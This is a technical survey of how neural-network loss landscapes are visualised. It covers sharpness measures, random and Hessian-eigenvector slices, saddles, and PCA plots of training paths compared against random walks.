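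Tsuzuku and colleagues propose a sharpness measure that accounts for the scale of both the rows and the columns of a weight matrix. It gives the weight in row i and column j a random change of typical size σᵢσ′ⱼ, and chooses the σ values to balance the curvature against the size of the weights. They tested it on classifiers trained with partly random labels, which force a network to memorise. For a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10, the measure's correlation with the gap between training and test accuracy was 0.91, against 0.71 for the trace of the Hessian. The measure produces a number, not a picture, but the test shows that weight scale distorts comparisons between normally trained networks, not only artificial ones.

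### Exploding values

Gabdullin found a different failure. Filter normalisation controls how far the weights move, but it does not control what happens to the outputs of the layers. In the networks he tested, the loss often grew so large away from the centre that the plot showed nothing useful. The table gives the results with filter normalisation:

| Network | Random directions, train mode | Random directions, eval mode | Hessian eigenvectors, train mode | Hessian eigenvectors, eval mode |
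|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | Explodes | Explodes | Large rise | Large rise |
| ResNet | Normal | Explodes | Normal | Explodes |
| AlexNet | Explodes | Explodes | Explodes | Explodes |
| SqueezeNet | Explodes | Explodes | Explodes | Explodes |
| MobileNet | Normal | Normal | Normal | Normal |
| Vision transformer | Normal | Normal | Normal | Normal |

ResNet is the clearest case of outdated batch-normalisation averages, since train mode fixes the problem. Gabdullin recommends train mode for such networks, though he points out that people use finished networks in eval mode. Rescaling an eigenvector filter by filter changes its direction, so the plots in the eigenvector columns no longer follow the Hessian's eigenvectors exactly.

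Gabdullin's plots also cover a much wider range, with α and β running from −20 to 20, while Li and colleagues drew their line plots from −1 to 1. With filter normalisation, α = 20 adds noise twenty times as long as each filter. If each layer's output grows in proportion to its weights, eight layers multiply the signal by 20⁸, or about 26 billion, compared with 16 at α = 1. Many of the explosions therefore probably reflect the distance from the trained weights more than the surface near them.

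### Transformers

The vision transformer's loss did not explode, probably because transformers normalise each input separately instead of using stored averages. But transformers have symmetries that filter normalisation was not designed for.

In an attention head, each token produces a query and a key, which are lists of numbers, and their dot product decides how much one token attends to another. Multiplying all queries by an invertible matrix A, and all keys by the transpose of A's inverse, leaves every dot product unchanged. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) describes this symmetry and a similar one between each head's value and output matrices. The smallest GPT-2 has 144 heads, with queries, keys and values of 64 numbers each. In each head, each symmetry has its own matrix with 64² = 4,096 free entries, so the model's 124 million parameters can move in about 1.2 million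 independent directions without changing any output.

Take a head with queries of only two numbers, (q₁, q₂), and keys (k₁, k₂). Replacing q₂ by q₂ + 10q₁ and k₁ by k₁ − 10k₂ changes nothing, because

q₁(k₁ − 10k₂) + (q₂ + 10q₁)k₂ = q₁k₁ + q₂k₂

If the original filters were perpendicular and equally long, the two new ones are about ten times as long, so filter normalisation adds about ten times as much noise to them. The curvature from those filters then looks about a hundred times as strong, even though the model behaves exactly as before.

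Da Silva, Dangel and Oore (2025), in *Hide & Seek*, argue that such symmetries explain why earlier studies found only a weak link between flatness and generalisation in transformers. They define sharpness on a space where all equivalent weight settings count as a single point.

Chen and colleagues drew their slices of language models along Gaussian directions without normalising them. They found that the basin of Qwen2.5-32B was nearly twice as wide as that of Qwen2.5-7B, and concluded that larger models are more robust to changes in their weights. But unnormalised noise moves large and small weights by the same typical amount, so part of the difference in width could come from the scale of the two models' weights.

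## What does a random slice say about curvature?

Filter normalisation controls how far a slice moves each filter, but the slice still covers only one or two directions out of millions. When those directions are random, the curvature in the plot is close to the average over all directions in parameter space. The direction of highest curvature, which limits the learning rate of gradient descent, contributes little to that average.

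### Why a random slice measures the trace

Consider a slice along a single direction d, f(α) = L(θ* + αd). The curvature at the centre of the plot is the second derivative

f″(0) = dᵀHd = Σ Hᵢⱼdᵢdⱼ

where Hᵢⱼ is the entry of the Hessian in row i and column j, and the sum runs over all pairs. Suppose each entry of d is an independent draw from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The product dᵢdⱼ then averages 0 if i and j differ and 1 if they are the same. Only the diagonal entries of the Hessian remain in the average, and their sum is the trace:

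average of f″(0) = Σ Hᵢᵢ = tr(H)

A Gaussian direction with N entries is about √N long. Scaling it to length 1 divides the curvature along it by about N, so the average curvature along a random unit direction is tr(H)/N, the mean eigenvalue of the Hessian H.

The reason is easier to see in terms of the eigenvectors. The components of d along them, z₁ to z_N, are also independent Gaussian draws, and

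dᵀHd = λ₁z₁² + λ₂z₂² + … + λ_N z_N²

where the λs are the eigenvalues. Every z² averages 1, so the largest eigenvalue gets no more weight than any other.

Hutchinson's method, a standard way to estimate the trace, averages dᵀHd over many random vectors. In *Visualizing High-Dimensional Loss Landscapes with Hessian Directions*, Böttcher and Wheeler (2022) estimated the trace from slices instead, by fitting a parabola to each slice between α = −0.05 and α = 0.05 and averaging the fitted curvatures. On two test functions with traces of 0 and 600, their estimates converged about as fast as Hutchinson's. In a later chapter, *Statistical Mechanics and Artificial Neural Networks*, Böttcher and Wheeler (2024) warn that fitting parabolas can be less accurate, because the user has to choose an interval in which the surface is close to a parabola.

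Filter normalisation changes the weights in the average. Within filter j, the direction is a random unit vector multiplied by the filter's length ‖θⱼ‖. The parts for different filters are independent, so their cross terms average zero. This gives

average of f″(0) = Σ (‖θⱼ‖² / nⱼ) · tr(Hⱼ)

where nⱼ is the number of weights in filter j and Hⱼ is the block of the Hessian that belongs to them. The factor ‖θⱼ‖²/nⱼ is the filter's mean squared weight. A filter with weights of typical size 0.1 therefore counts 100 times as much, per unit of curvature, as one with weights of typical size 0.01.

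### Two networks with a million parameters

In most trained networks, the majority of the Hessian's eigenvalues are near zero and a few are large and positive, according to *Visualizing the loss landscapes of physics-informed neural networks* (2026). The two invented networks below follow that pattern.

| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Ten largest eigenvalues | 500 each | 25 each |
| Other 999,990 eigenvalues | 0.001 each | 0.01 each |
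| Sharpness | 500 | 25 |
| Trace | about 6,000 | about 10,250 |
| Average curvature along a random unit direction | 0.006 | 0.010 |
| Largest stable learning rate for gradient descent | 0.004 | 0.08 |

Network A is 20 times as sharp, but it looks flatter on a random slice. A random unit direction has a component of about 1/√N = 0.001 along any given eigenvector, and curvature depends on the square of that component. Each of A's eigenvalues of 500 therefore adds about 0.0005 to the curvature of the slice. Moving the weights 0.1 along A's sharpest direction raises the loss by 2.5, while the same move along a random direction raises it by about 0.00003.

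Drawing more slices would not reveal the problem. The curvature of A's slices varies by about 0.002 from draw to draw, and B's by about 0.0001, so A looks flatter than B in about 95% of draws. When ten random slices of a network look alike, as they did for Li and colleagues' nine-layer classifier, that is evidence that the average curvature is stable, but not that the network has no sharp directions.

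How misleading a slice is depends on how much of the trace comes from the largest eigenvalues, which supply 83% of it in network A and only 2% in network B. Kiselev and Grabovoy (2026), in *Curvature-Aligned Probing for Local Loss-Landscape Stabilization*, studied a related question by measuring how much the loss near a small transformer's trained weights changes when one example is added to the training set. Sampling only along the top Hessian eigenvectors gave almost the same result as sampling in every direction, which suggests that most of the change occurs along those eigenvectors. However, both measurements include the change in loss at the centre point, which is the same for any choice of directions and may account for some of the agreement.

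### Saddles that look like minima

A surface plot uses two random directions, d and e, so its curvature at the centre is a 2 × 2 matrix. The diagonal entries are a = dᵀHd and c = eᵀHe, and the off-diagonal entry is b = dᵀHe. The strongest and weakest curvatures in the plot are

½ · (a + c ± √(4b² + (a − c)²))

On average, a and c both equal the trace and b equals zero, so the average plot is a round bowl if the trace is positive. A saddle is a point with zero gradient where the loss rises in some directions and falls in others. If its total upward curvature exceeds its total downward curvature, the plot will usually look like a minimum.

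Li and colleagues described the plot's curvatures as weighted averages of the full surface's principal curvatures (the Hessian's eigenvalues), with random weights that follow a chi-square distribution. Böttcher and Wheeler reject this and describe the plot's curvatures as weighted averages of the Hessian's entries. Li and colleagues' description is nearly right along a single random direction, where the weights z² in the sum of λz² above follow a chi-square distribution but do not add up to one. In a plane, the directions of strongest and weakest curvature depend on the Hessian, so the weights no longer follow that distribution.

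The correction does not affect Li and colleagues' main conclusion. If a plot shows negative curvature, the full surface does too, because the plot contains a direction in which the true loss bends downward. A plot that looks convex shows only that positive curvature dominates.

To show how easily a saddle disappears, Böttcher and Wheeler used the function

L(θ) = ½θ₂ₙ₊₁ · (θ₁² + … + θₘ² − θₘ₊₁² − … − θ₂ₙ²)

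with n = 900 and m = 1,000, which has 1,801 variables. At the point where the last variable is 1 and the rest are 0, the gradient is zero. The Hessian there has 1,000 eigenvalues of 1, 800 of −1 and one of 0. (The 2022 paper counts 900 negative eigenvalues, but the formula gives 800, and the 2024 chapter corrects the count.)

The loss falls along 44% of the axes, yet only about 0.5% of 10,000 random planes showed a saddle. The Hessian's trace is 200, so a and c, the curvatures along a plane's two directions, both average 200. They typically vary by about 60, and the cross term b by about 42, so a random plane rarely has a direction of negative curvature.

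Whether a random plane shows a saddle depends on the balance between upward and downward directions. With 500 of each, the trace is zero, and about 30% of random planes did not show the saddle. With 800 upward and 200 downward, almost none showed it.

How people average several plots also affects the result. In the balanced case, averaging the largest and smallest curvatures of many planes gives one positive and one negative number, which correctly indicates a saddle, whereas averaging the 2 × 2 matrices before computing curvatures wrongly indicates a flat surface. The averages needed between 1,000 and 10,000 planes to settle, far more than people usually draw for a real network.

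### Plotting along Hessian eigenvectors

Böttcher and Wheeler propose replacing the random directions with two eigenvectors, one for the largest positive eigenvalue and one for the most negative. They find them in three steps:

1. Compute the eigenvalue of largest magnitude, λ₁, and its eigenvector, using only products of the Hessian with a vector.
2. Subtract λ₁ from every eigenvalue by replacing each product Hv with Hv − λ₁v, and again find the eigenvalue of largest magnitude.
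3. Add λ₁ back to the result.

They applied this to a ResNet-56 with 855,770 parameters, trained on CIFAR-10 with SGD. Its largest eigenvalue was 5,007.9 and its smallest was −16.4. Subtracting the largest from both gives 0 and −5,024.3, which makes the most negative eigenvalue the easiest to find. The trained network appeared to be at a minimum when plotted along filter-normalised random directions. The plot along the two eigenvectors showed a saddle, with the loss falling slightly in one direction.

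The difference was larger for DenseNet-121, which has about 7 million parameters and had eigenvalues of 1,937.5 and −109.1. Moving about 0.2 along the direction of negative curvature cut the training loss to less than a tenth of its value at the centre. The same point had a high loss on the test images, so the eigenvector plot showed a way to fit the training data better but not a better classifier.

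Other researchers instead plot the loss along the eigenvectors with the two largest eigenvalues. *A Geometric Perspective on Stabilizing Value Conflict Resolution* (2026) uses them because random filter-normalised directions often miss the sharpest changes in the loss. *Landscaper* extends the idea to more than two eigenvectors, citing earlier findings that training moves mostly within the space spanned by the leading ones. If both eigenvalues are positive, the plot shows sharpness well but cannot show a saddle.

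Eigenvector plots show the directions of extreme curvature, so they are not typical of the surface as a whole. They also bring back the problem of weight scale. Böttcher and Wheeler do not normalise the eigenvectors, arguing that the Hessian already takes the network's parameters into account, but they acknowledge that rescaling the weights can still change the curvature.

The eigenvectors can also change during training. *Characterizing Optimizer-Dependent Training Dynamics Through Hessian Eigenvector Displacement and Localization* (2026) points out that the space spanned by the leading eigenvectors can stay fairly stable while individual ones rotate within it or swap order. It also finds that the choice of optimizer affects how much the dominant curvature varies. Eigenvector plots from different optimizers or different steps can therefore show different planes. Equal eigenvalues can leave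 the plane undefined, as in network A above, where any direction in the ten-dimensional steep space is a top eigenvector.

### Li and colleagues' eigenvalue check

Li and colleagues also checked whether their plots might hide negative curvature. At each point of their filter-normalised surface plots, they computed the largest and smallest eigenvalues of the full Hessian and mapped the ratio |λmin/λmax|. A value near zero means any negative curvature is small compared with the largest positive curvature.

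In the regions that looked convex, the most negative eigenvalue of the Hessian was small relative to the largest positive one. For a DenseNet, the ratio was below 1% over a large part of the plot. The chaotic regions, such as those around deep networks without skip connections, had large negative eigenvalues. "Visualizing the Loss Landscape of Neural Nets" concluded that no major non-convex features were missing from the plots.

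Böttcher and Wheeler's eigenvalues for ResNet-56 agree with this, with a ratio of 0.3%. Their DenseNet-121 has a ratio of 5.6%, several times that of Li and colleagues' DenseNet, although the two came from separate training runs. Even a small ratio does not rule out useful downward directions, because a gentle slope can lead to a much lower loss if it continues far enough.

The check also does not address the problem in the example of networks A and B. Both networks have only positive eigenvalues, so a map of the ratio would make both look perfectly convex without showing that one is 20 times as sharp as the other. Li and colleagues computed λmax at every point, and mapping it directly would have tested whether their plots rank networks by sharpness.

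### Random and worst-case directions in language models

Chen and colleagues found the language-model basins described in the previous section by looking along random directions. They also searched for the weight change of the same length that raised the loss most, pulling the change back to that length after each step.

The comparison covered Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and an 8-billion-parameter Mistral model. The random slices showed a basin for general knowledge, mathematics, coding and safety. Along the worst-case direction, every score collapsed at the smallest step in the plot, and the curves coincided.

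Chen and colleagues also tested statistically whether the basin depended on which random directions they drew. For Qwen2.5-7B, they established with 99% confidence that more than 90% of random directions leave the safety score unchanged at the perturbation size they tested. This supports a claim about typical directions, but it doesn't limit how much the score can worsen along the others.

Step length partly explains why the plot shows a basin along random directions and a cliff along the worst-case one. A Gaussian direction with seven billion entries has a length of about 84,000, so a step of α = 0.002 moves the weights a distance of about 170. A random direction spreads that distance over billions of weights, while the worst-case direction can concentrate it where changes do the most damage. Every score had already collapsed at the first step, so the plot does not show how far the weights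 can safely move in the worst-case direction.

Random slices miss directions that improve a model as well as directions that damage it. Fine-tuning can still make these models better, so the loss must fall in some directions, but none appear in the random slices. Chen and colleagues explain that such directions are very sparse, and a random vector is almost perpendicular to them.

The directions that training follows lie between the random and adversarial extremes. Chen and colleagues plotted slices from Qwen2.5-7B towards fine-tuned versions of it, scaling these directions to the same length as the random ones. The slice towards an official version trained on similar data resembled the random one. The slice towards a version trained on Alpaca, a dataset of instructions and answers, had a narrower basin with steeper walls. How robust a model looks therefore depends on whether the plotted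 direction is random, adversarial or one that an optimizer would take.

### Smooth slices around a sharper solution

In *How the Optimizer Shapes Learned Solutions in Equivariant Neural Networks*, Stupariu and Manolache tested how their Adam and Muon slices related to curvature. They trained PointNet, DGCNN and EGNN to classify 3D objects from the ModelNet40 dataset. For each optimizer, they tuned the learning rate and weight decay, trained with four random seeds, and analysed the model whose accuracy was closest to the average. Muon was more accurate on all three networks, by 2 to 5 percentage points.

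Muon's slices looked smoother than Adam's for PointNet and DGCNN, but not for EGNN. Stupariu and Manolache then estimated the Hessian's top eigenvalue and, with Hutchinson's method, its trace at the same trained weights, using a fixed subset of the data.

| Network | Measure | Adam | Muon | Muon ÷ Adam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet | Top eigenvalue | 32.75 | 714.49 | 21.8 |
| PointNet | Trace | 482.61 | 7,362.05 | 15.3 |
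| DGCNN | Top eigenvalue | 12.14 | 136.23 | 11.2 |
| DGCNN | Trace | 184.47 | 1,218.74 | 6.6 |
| EGNN | Top eigenvalue | 27.14 | 128.83 | 4.7 |
| EGNN | Trace | 402.37 | 1,472.78 | 3.7 |

Muon's solutions had higher curvature on every measure, even for the networks whose Muon slices looked smoother. Stupariu and Manolache conclude that the smoother contours are not evidence of a flatter solution, and that slices and Hessian estimates capture different properties of the surface.

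Averaging over directions could explain a smooth slice around a solution with a large top eigenvalue, as in network A. It cannot explain a smooth slice around a solution with a large trace, because the average curvature along an unnormalised random slice is the trace. On such a slice, Muon's PointNet solution should look about 15 times as curved as Adam's. Even without the top eigenvalues, Muon's trace is 14.8 times as large, so the difference does not come from one extreme direction.

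Part of the answer may be that a smooth slice need not be flat. The curve 50α² is a regular bowl with a curvature of 100. The curve ½α² + 0.02(1 − cos 20α) has a curvature of only 9 at its centre, but its ripples create extra dips on both sides. A reader who judges the two by the regularity of their contours would prefer the first, although its curvature at the centre is about 11 times higher.

Filter normalisation is another possible explanation. The slices used normalised directions, so their average curvature is the weighted trace above, while the table gives the raw one. If Muon's curvature is mainly in filters with small weights, the normalised slice will show little of it. The size of the weights could account for the whole ratio. If all the curvature came from filters that feed into batch normalisation, and Muon's filters were the same as Adam's but 3.9 times shorter, the raw trace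 would be 15 times as large and the normalised slices would be identical. The paper does not compare the lengths of the filters, so this is a guess.

The plotting range could also matter. The Hessian describes the surface very close to the trained weights, but a normalised slice can extend to changes as large as the weights. Muon's solution could lie in a small steep dip inside a wide smooth bowl. A grid of 51 points from −1 to 1 has points 0.04 apart, so a dip 0.01 wide at the centre would affect only the middle point. The surface around Adam's solution could be flat at the centre and irregular further out.

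Nobody has tested which of these explanations is right. Computing the weighted trace at both sets of weights would show how much of the gap comes from normalisation. If the weighted trace were still much larger for Muon, a much finer slice near the centre would show whether the remaining curvature is confined to a small region. Each comparison used one trained model per optimizer, so repeating it across the four seeds would show how much the ratios vary.

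## What does a plot of the training path show?

A slice shows the loss surface around one set of weights. To compare the paths optimizers take, researchers project the weights saved during training onto two axes and connect the points. The choice of axes largely determines how the plot looks, and the random directions used for slices do not work for plotting paths.

A random direction is almost perpendicular to the training path. Li and colleagues estimate the expected absolute cosine similarity between two Gaussian vectors with n entries as about √(2/(πn)), or 0.0008 for a million weights. If training moves the weights a distance of 100, the expected displacement along a random axis is only about 0.08. When Li and colleagues projected an SGD run onto two random directions, the path covered a tiny range and seemed to wander randomly. Replacing one random axis with the line from start to finish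 makes the path look straight, because the remaining random axis captures almost none of the sideways movement.

### PCA on saved checkpoints

A better choice is to compute the axes from the path itself. Lorch (2016), in *Visualizing Deep Network Training Trajectories with PCA*, did this for small image classifiers, and Li and colleagues added the loss surface underneath. The method has five steps:

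1. Save the weights at regular intervals. On CIFAR-10, Lorch saved them every 5 steps for 5,000 steps, which gave 1,000 checkpoints of 145,578 weights each.
2. Write each checkpoint as one row of a matrix. Li and colleagues first subtract the final weights θₙ, so that the path ends at the origin.
3. Find the two perpendicular unit directions, b₁ and b₂, along which the rows vary most. PCA usually subtracts the average row first.
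4. Place checkpoint i at x = ⟨θᵢ − θₙ, b₁⟩ and y = ⟨θᵢ − θₙ, b₂⟩.
5. For the contours, evaluate the loss at θₙ + xb₁ + yb₂ on a grid.

Step 3 can use the table of dot products between checkpoints instead of a covariance matrix with one row per weight. Both have the same non-zero eigenvalues, and for 1,000 checkpoints the table has only 1,000 rows. Dividing each eigenvalue by the sum of all the eigenvalues gives the share of the path's variance along that component.

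Li and colleagues applied principal component analysis to the training paths of their small-batch and large-batch VGG-9 runs. Two components accounted for 40% to 90% of the variation, and the researchers concluded that the paths are extremely low-dimensional. They linked this to the wide, nearly convex regions in their surface plots.

Lorch found an even more regular pattern. In every successful run, with SGD or Adam, the first component increased steadily. The second rose and then fell, usually turning about halfway through. Some higher components traced circles and loops, and Lorch suggested that these might be real oscillations, since gradient descent with momentum behaves like a set of damped springs near a minimum.

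### A random walk gives the same picture

Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, asked what PCA shows when there is nothing to find. They studied a point that starts at the origin and takes n independent random steps with an average of zero, in a space with far more than n dimensions. The argument runs as follows:

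1. Random steps in so many dimensions are nearly perpendicular to each other. With steps of typical length 1, the dot product of the positions at times s and t is therefore about the number of steps they share, which is the smaller of s and t.
2. The table of dot products is then the same for every such walk, so PCA gives the same shares every time.
3. After subtracting the average position, the eigenvectors of this table are cosine waves in time, cos(πkt/n), and the k-th eigenvalue is about n²/(π²k²).
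4. The sum of 1/k² over all k is π²/6, so component k holds a share of 6/(π²k²).

In a high-dimensional random walk, the first principal component holds 61% of the variance, the second 15% and the third 7%. The first two hold 76%, which Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein round to 80%, and the first twelve hold about 95%. A simulated walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions closely matched the formula for these shares. The walk has no preferred direction, so the first component is the direction it happened to drift, and a second walk would have a completely different one.

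The cosine waves also determine the shape of the plot. The first coordinate, A·cos(πt/n), moves steadily from one side to the other, while the second, (A/2)·cos(2πt/n), turns around halfway. Plotted against each other, they form a parabola. Higher components form loops called Lissajous curves, the patterns made by two oscillations of different frequency. This accounts for Lorch's two regular components and offers a simpler explanation of the oscillations.

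The result holds for any step distribution with zero mean and finite variance, provided the steps spread over many more dimensions than there are steps. Rescaling each weight's step, as Adam does, would change the distribution of steps but not the shares. Momentum doesn't change the shares either if the walk is long enough.

A real loss pulls the weights back, so Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein also placed the walk in a bowl, where each step first multiplies the position by 1 − α. Starting from the minimum, the point at first moves as it would on a flat loss. After roughly 1/(α(2 − α)) steps, or about 50 for α = 0.01, it stops moving outwards and wanders at a fixed distance from the minimum. If the bowl is steeper in some directions than in others, the walk takes longer to reach this limit in the shallow directions, which eventually dominate the PCA plot. A path plot of a long run therefore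 mainly shows the flattest directions, while the top Hessian eigenvectors in the previous section are the steepest.

### How close real training comes

Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein compared the theory with two models trained with SGD. The first was a linear classifier on CIFAR-10. Early in training, its path was more directed than a random walk. By the middle of training, the shares of variance had flattened out after the first component, as they do for a random walk that has settled in a bowl.

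The second was ResNet-50, trained for 150,000 steps on ImageNet, a large image dataset, with momentum and without batch normalisation. PCA on its 25 million weights required too much computation, so they first projected the weights onto 30,000 random dimensions. The shares of variance generally matched those of a random walk, except that the first component's share was larger, especially near the end of training. The plotted curves looked almost the same as the theoretical ones. The published abstract adds a small network trained on handwritten digits and describes the training paths of all three networks as resembling a random walk with drift, a walk with a steady push in one direction.

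Training lowers the loss and a pure random walk does not, yet a PCA plot looks much the same whether the movement is directed or random. Learning could show up in the drift. The useful quantity is how far the first principal component's share of the variance exceeds its value for a random walk, which depends on how the PCA was done.

In *Optimizer-Induced Low-Dimensional Drift and Transverse Dynamics in Transformer Training*, Xu (2026) trained a 51-million-parameter transformer with AdamW on simple stories and saved the weights every 200 steps for 10,000 steps. Xu then measured each checkpoint's displacement from the starting weights, without subtracting the average. In each of the eight transformer blocks, one direction accounted for 78% to 81% of the squared displacement. Xu calls this direction the "backbone" and attributes it to the way AdamW accumulates gradients.

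A random walk analysed in the same way has a first share of 8/π², or 81%. Xu also reports shares after scaling every displacement to length one, and these are close to the random-walk values too. The table compares the reported shares with values calculated for random walks.

| Path | Treatment before PCA | First share | Second share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random walk | Average subtracted | 61% | 15% |
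| Random walk plus a steady drift three times as long | Average subtracted | 92% | 3% |
| Physics-informed network | Average subtracted | 90% | 6% |
| Random walk | Measured from the start | 81% | 9% |
| Xu's transformer | Measured from the start | 79% | not given |
| Random walk | Measured from the start, scaled to length one | 69% | 13% |
| Xu's transformer | Measured from the start, scaled to length one | 71–72% | 12% |

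*Visualizing the loss landscapes of physics-informed neural networks*, the source of the physics-informed network, infers that the landscape is rather simple from the optimizer's perspective. It bases this on the network's shares of variance and on the smooth, convex loss in the plane. The shares alone do not support the inference, because a drifting random walk on any surface would have similar ones.

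Xu's ablations support the same conclusion. Lowering β₂, the decay rate of Adam's squared-gradient average, from 0.99 to 0.80 left the first share, without scaling, between 79% and 83%. At β₂ = 0 the path became about 1,300 times as long and the model failed the recall task that Xu had mixed into training, but the share was still 81%.

Xu also found that gradients from single batches were almost perpendicular to the backbone, while 200-step updates had cosines of 0.15 to 0.34 with it. Some of this alignment would appear even without drift, because each update is one of about 50 that make up the path, and a single step in a 50-step random walk can have a cosine of up to 0.2 with the first component. The values above 0.2 suggest some real drift.

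The comparison with SGD is weaker evidence than it looks because the SGD runs had learned little. Xu takes the SGD paths' first share of 100% as a sign that AdamW creates the richer structure, but the final validation loss was 8.12 for plain SGD and 5.10 with momentum, against 1.59 for AdamW.

Weight decay probably explains why their paths were so straight, since it moves the weights directly towards zero. If the warm-up was linear, decay alone at Xu's settings would move the weights by about 40% of their initial length between steps 600 and 2,000 without momentum and by about 55% with it, which is 1.36 times as far. Xu measured distances of 40.2 and 54.2, a ratio of 1.35.

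### Features that are no evidence about the optimizer

Several common features of path plots therefore need no explanation in terms of the optimizer. These include a smooth arc, a turn about halfway, loops in the higher components, and around 80% of the variance falling in the first two components. Lorch saw the arc with both SGD and Adam. A path that slows near its end is not informative either. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein trained a linear model on synthetic data, measured how fast its steps shrank, and gave a random walk steps that shrank at the same rate. The two sets of plots looked very similar.

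Some features of these plots are informative. Lorch's paths were dense and jagged at low momentum and became smooth arcs at high momentum, as expected from averaging over past gradients. In Li and colleagues' plots of runs with weight decay and small batches, the path circled the solution while the learning rate was high, then kinked and dropped inwards when the rate fell. A random-walk artefact would not produce a kink that coincides with a change in the training settings.

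Chatzimichailidis and colleagues call PCA useless for plotting the training path because it always gives the same figure. They propose plotting the path along the Hessian's top two eigenvectors instead. For LeNet, a small classifier, the PCA plot showed the path spiralling into the minimum, while the eigenvector plot showed it descending into a valley and then moving slowly along it.

Calling the path in the eigenvector plane the "true" path claims too much, because that plane contains only the two steepest directions at one point. The random walk in a bowl suggests that most of the net movement builds up in the shallow directions. Each plot therefore leaves out most of what the other shows. PCA can still be useful if the reader compares its shares of variance with those of a random walk.

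### Two optimizers on one plot

Lorch left open whether a single PCA over several runs would be useful. People now routinely do this by stacking the checkpoints of all runs into one matrix. One problem is that the longest path has the most influence on the axes, because PCA picks the directions of greatest variance, and variance grows with the square of distance.

Suppose Adam and SGD start from the same weights and each moves like a random walk, but Adam's path is ten times as long. In a PCA fitted to both paths, Adam then contributes about a hundred times as much variance as SGD. The variance of Adam's kth component is proportional to 100/k² (100, 25, 11 and so on), while SGD's largest component has a variance of 1 on the same scale. SGD's main direction would rank level with Adam's tenth, so both plotted axes would come from Adam. SGD would appear as a cluster of dots near the start, however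 far it had travelled relative to its own scale. The two axes would still account for about 75% of the total variance, although they would capture almost none of SGD's.

Path lengths can differ by this much. Xu measured a displacement of 24.9 for AdamW over its first 600 steps and only 0.26 for SGD with momentum between steps 2,000 and 2,400, when its loss had levelled off. The ratio is about 96 in distance and more than 9,000 in variance, so a joint PCA of these two segments would show SGD as a single dot. A later section covers how far Adam usually travels. Whenever path lengths differ, a reader can't conclude from a joint plot that one optimizer "barely moved" or "explored more". Saving more checkpoints from one run also tilts the axes toward that run.

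Dividing each path's displacements by the path's length would give every optimizer equal influence on the axes, though the plot would no longer show how far each one went. Reporting the share of each path's variance that the plane captures would show when the plot leaves out much of a path's variation.

*Towards Practical Second-Order Optimizers in Deep Learning* (Martins Gomes, 2025) uses a joint plot of training paths to argue that a new optimizer, AdaFisher, converges faster than Adam and three other methods. The surface under the paths is interpolated from the losses recorded along them. No network was evaluated between the paths, so the surface's height there is a guess, and a hill or valley separating two optimizers may not exist. The loss curves in the same thesis are better evidence about speed.

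Joint PCA can show that two groups of finished networks differ. *Neural network optimization strategies and the topography of the loss landscape* (2026) applied kernel PCA, a version of PCA that can follow curved structure, to 48 sets of weights from SGD and 48 from BFGS, which estimates curvature from successive gradients. The two groups separated clearly, mainly along the first component, for all four types of network tested. With this many runs from each optimizer, the separation is evidence of a systematic difference in position, but it doesn't show whether the loss is higher between the groups.

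### The loss under a dot

Most path plots place the dots over loss contours, which invites the reader to read off the loss at each checkpoint. That reading is usually wrong. A checkpoint p rarely lies on the plotted plane, and Moustafa, Kummer and colleagues (2025), in *Visualization and Analysis of the Loss Landscape in Graph Neural Networks*, write its position as

p = θ* + x·b₁ + y·b₂ + r

where θ* is the final set of weights and r is the part of the checkpoint's position that the plane leaves out. The contour under the dot gives the loss at θ* + x·b₁ + y·b₂, which is a different network from p.

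The part of a checkpoint's position that lies outside the plotted plane, r, can be large. If two components hold 76% of the variance, the typical length of r is √0.24, or 49%, of the checkpoints' typical distance from the path's average. Across Li and colleagues' range of 40% to 90%, that figure falls from 77% to 32%. The effect on the loss depends on the direction of r. If the plane runs along a valley floor and r extends 0.1 in a direction with curvature 100, the checkpoint's loss is 0.5 higher than the loss on the contour plot.

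Some software, such as the GradVis algorithm by Chatzimichailidis and colleagues, hides the gap by computing the height of each dot at its projected position, so the path always lies exactly on the surface. GradVis also applies filter normalisation to the PCA directions, which rotates them, so they are no longer the directions of greatest variance and are generally not perpendicular. Simple dot products then give the wrong coordinates, so the software has to solve a small system of equations for each checkpoint.

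An author can report the gap with little extra work by evaluating each checkpoint on the same data as the contours and plotting its true loss alongside the loss at the projected point, step by step. Colouring the dots by true loss, on the same scale as the contours, also shows the gap. The length of r as a fraction of the checkpoint's distance from θ* shows how much of the movement the plane misses.

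Moustafa and colleagues report a reconstruction error, the sum of the absolute entries of r. They also replace PCA with two directions that gradient descent finds. For one graph neural network (a network for data such as citation links), their method lowered the average error from 298 to 215 on the Cora dataset. For another graph neural network, it raised the error from 1,887 to 2,141 but ran 7.6 times as fast.

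PCA already finds the plane through the average with the smallest squared error, so the improvement must come from the different error measure or from how they ran PCA. The sum also grows with the number of weights, so it is unsuitable for comparing networks of different sizes. It measures distance, so a small error can still come with a large difference in loss.

### Paths through the space of predictions

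Another approach plots the network's predictions instead of its weights. *The Training Process of Many Deep Networks Explores the Same Low-Dimensional Manifold* (Mao, Griniasty and colleagues, 2023) describes each checkpoint by the probabilities it gives to every class for a fixed set of images. Two networks that make the same predictions then land on the same point, even if their weights differ in scale. Networks of different architectures can also share a plot.

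For two networks with predicted probabilities p and q, the distance is

−(1/N) · Σₙ log Σ꜀ √(pₙ(c)·qₙ(c))

where n runs over the N images and c over the classes. It is zero when the predictions agree. On one image with two classes, predictions of (0.5, 0.5) and (0.9, 0.1) are about 0.11 apart.

A method related to PCA then turns the table of distances into coordinates. It keeps the distances exact by subtracting differences along some axes from the squared distance instead of adding them, so dots that look far apart can be close. On CIFAR-10, the second axis is one of these subtracted axes. Many trained networks appear more than 4 units from the point representing perfect predictions, although their true distance from it is below 0.2.

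Mao and colleagues trained networks in 2,296 configurations on CIFAR-10, varying the architecture, optimizer (SGD, SGD with Nesterov acceleration, or Adam), batch size, regularisation and starting weights. Checkpoints saved during training gave 151,407 models. Of 450,000 dimensions, three preserved 76% of the structure in the distances between these models, and 50 preserved 98%.

The random-walk objection is weaker here than for a single path, because independent random walks would go in perpendicular directions, and no three axes could capture thousands of them. But common endpoints explain some of the similarity, since nearly all the networks start by giving every class about the same probability, and those that train well finish close to the correct labels.

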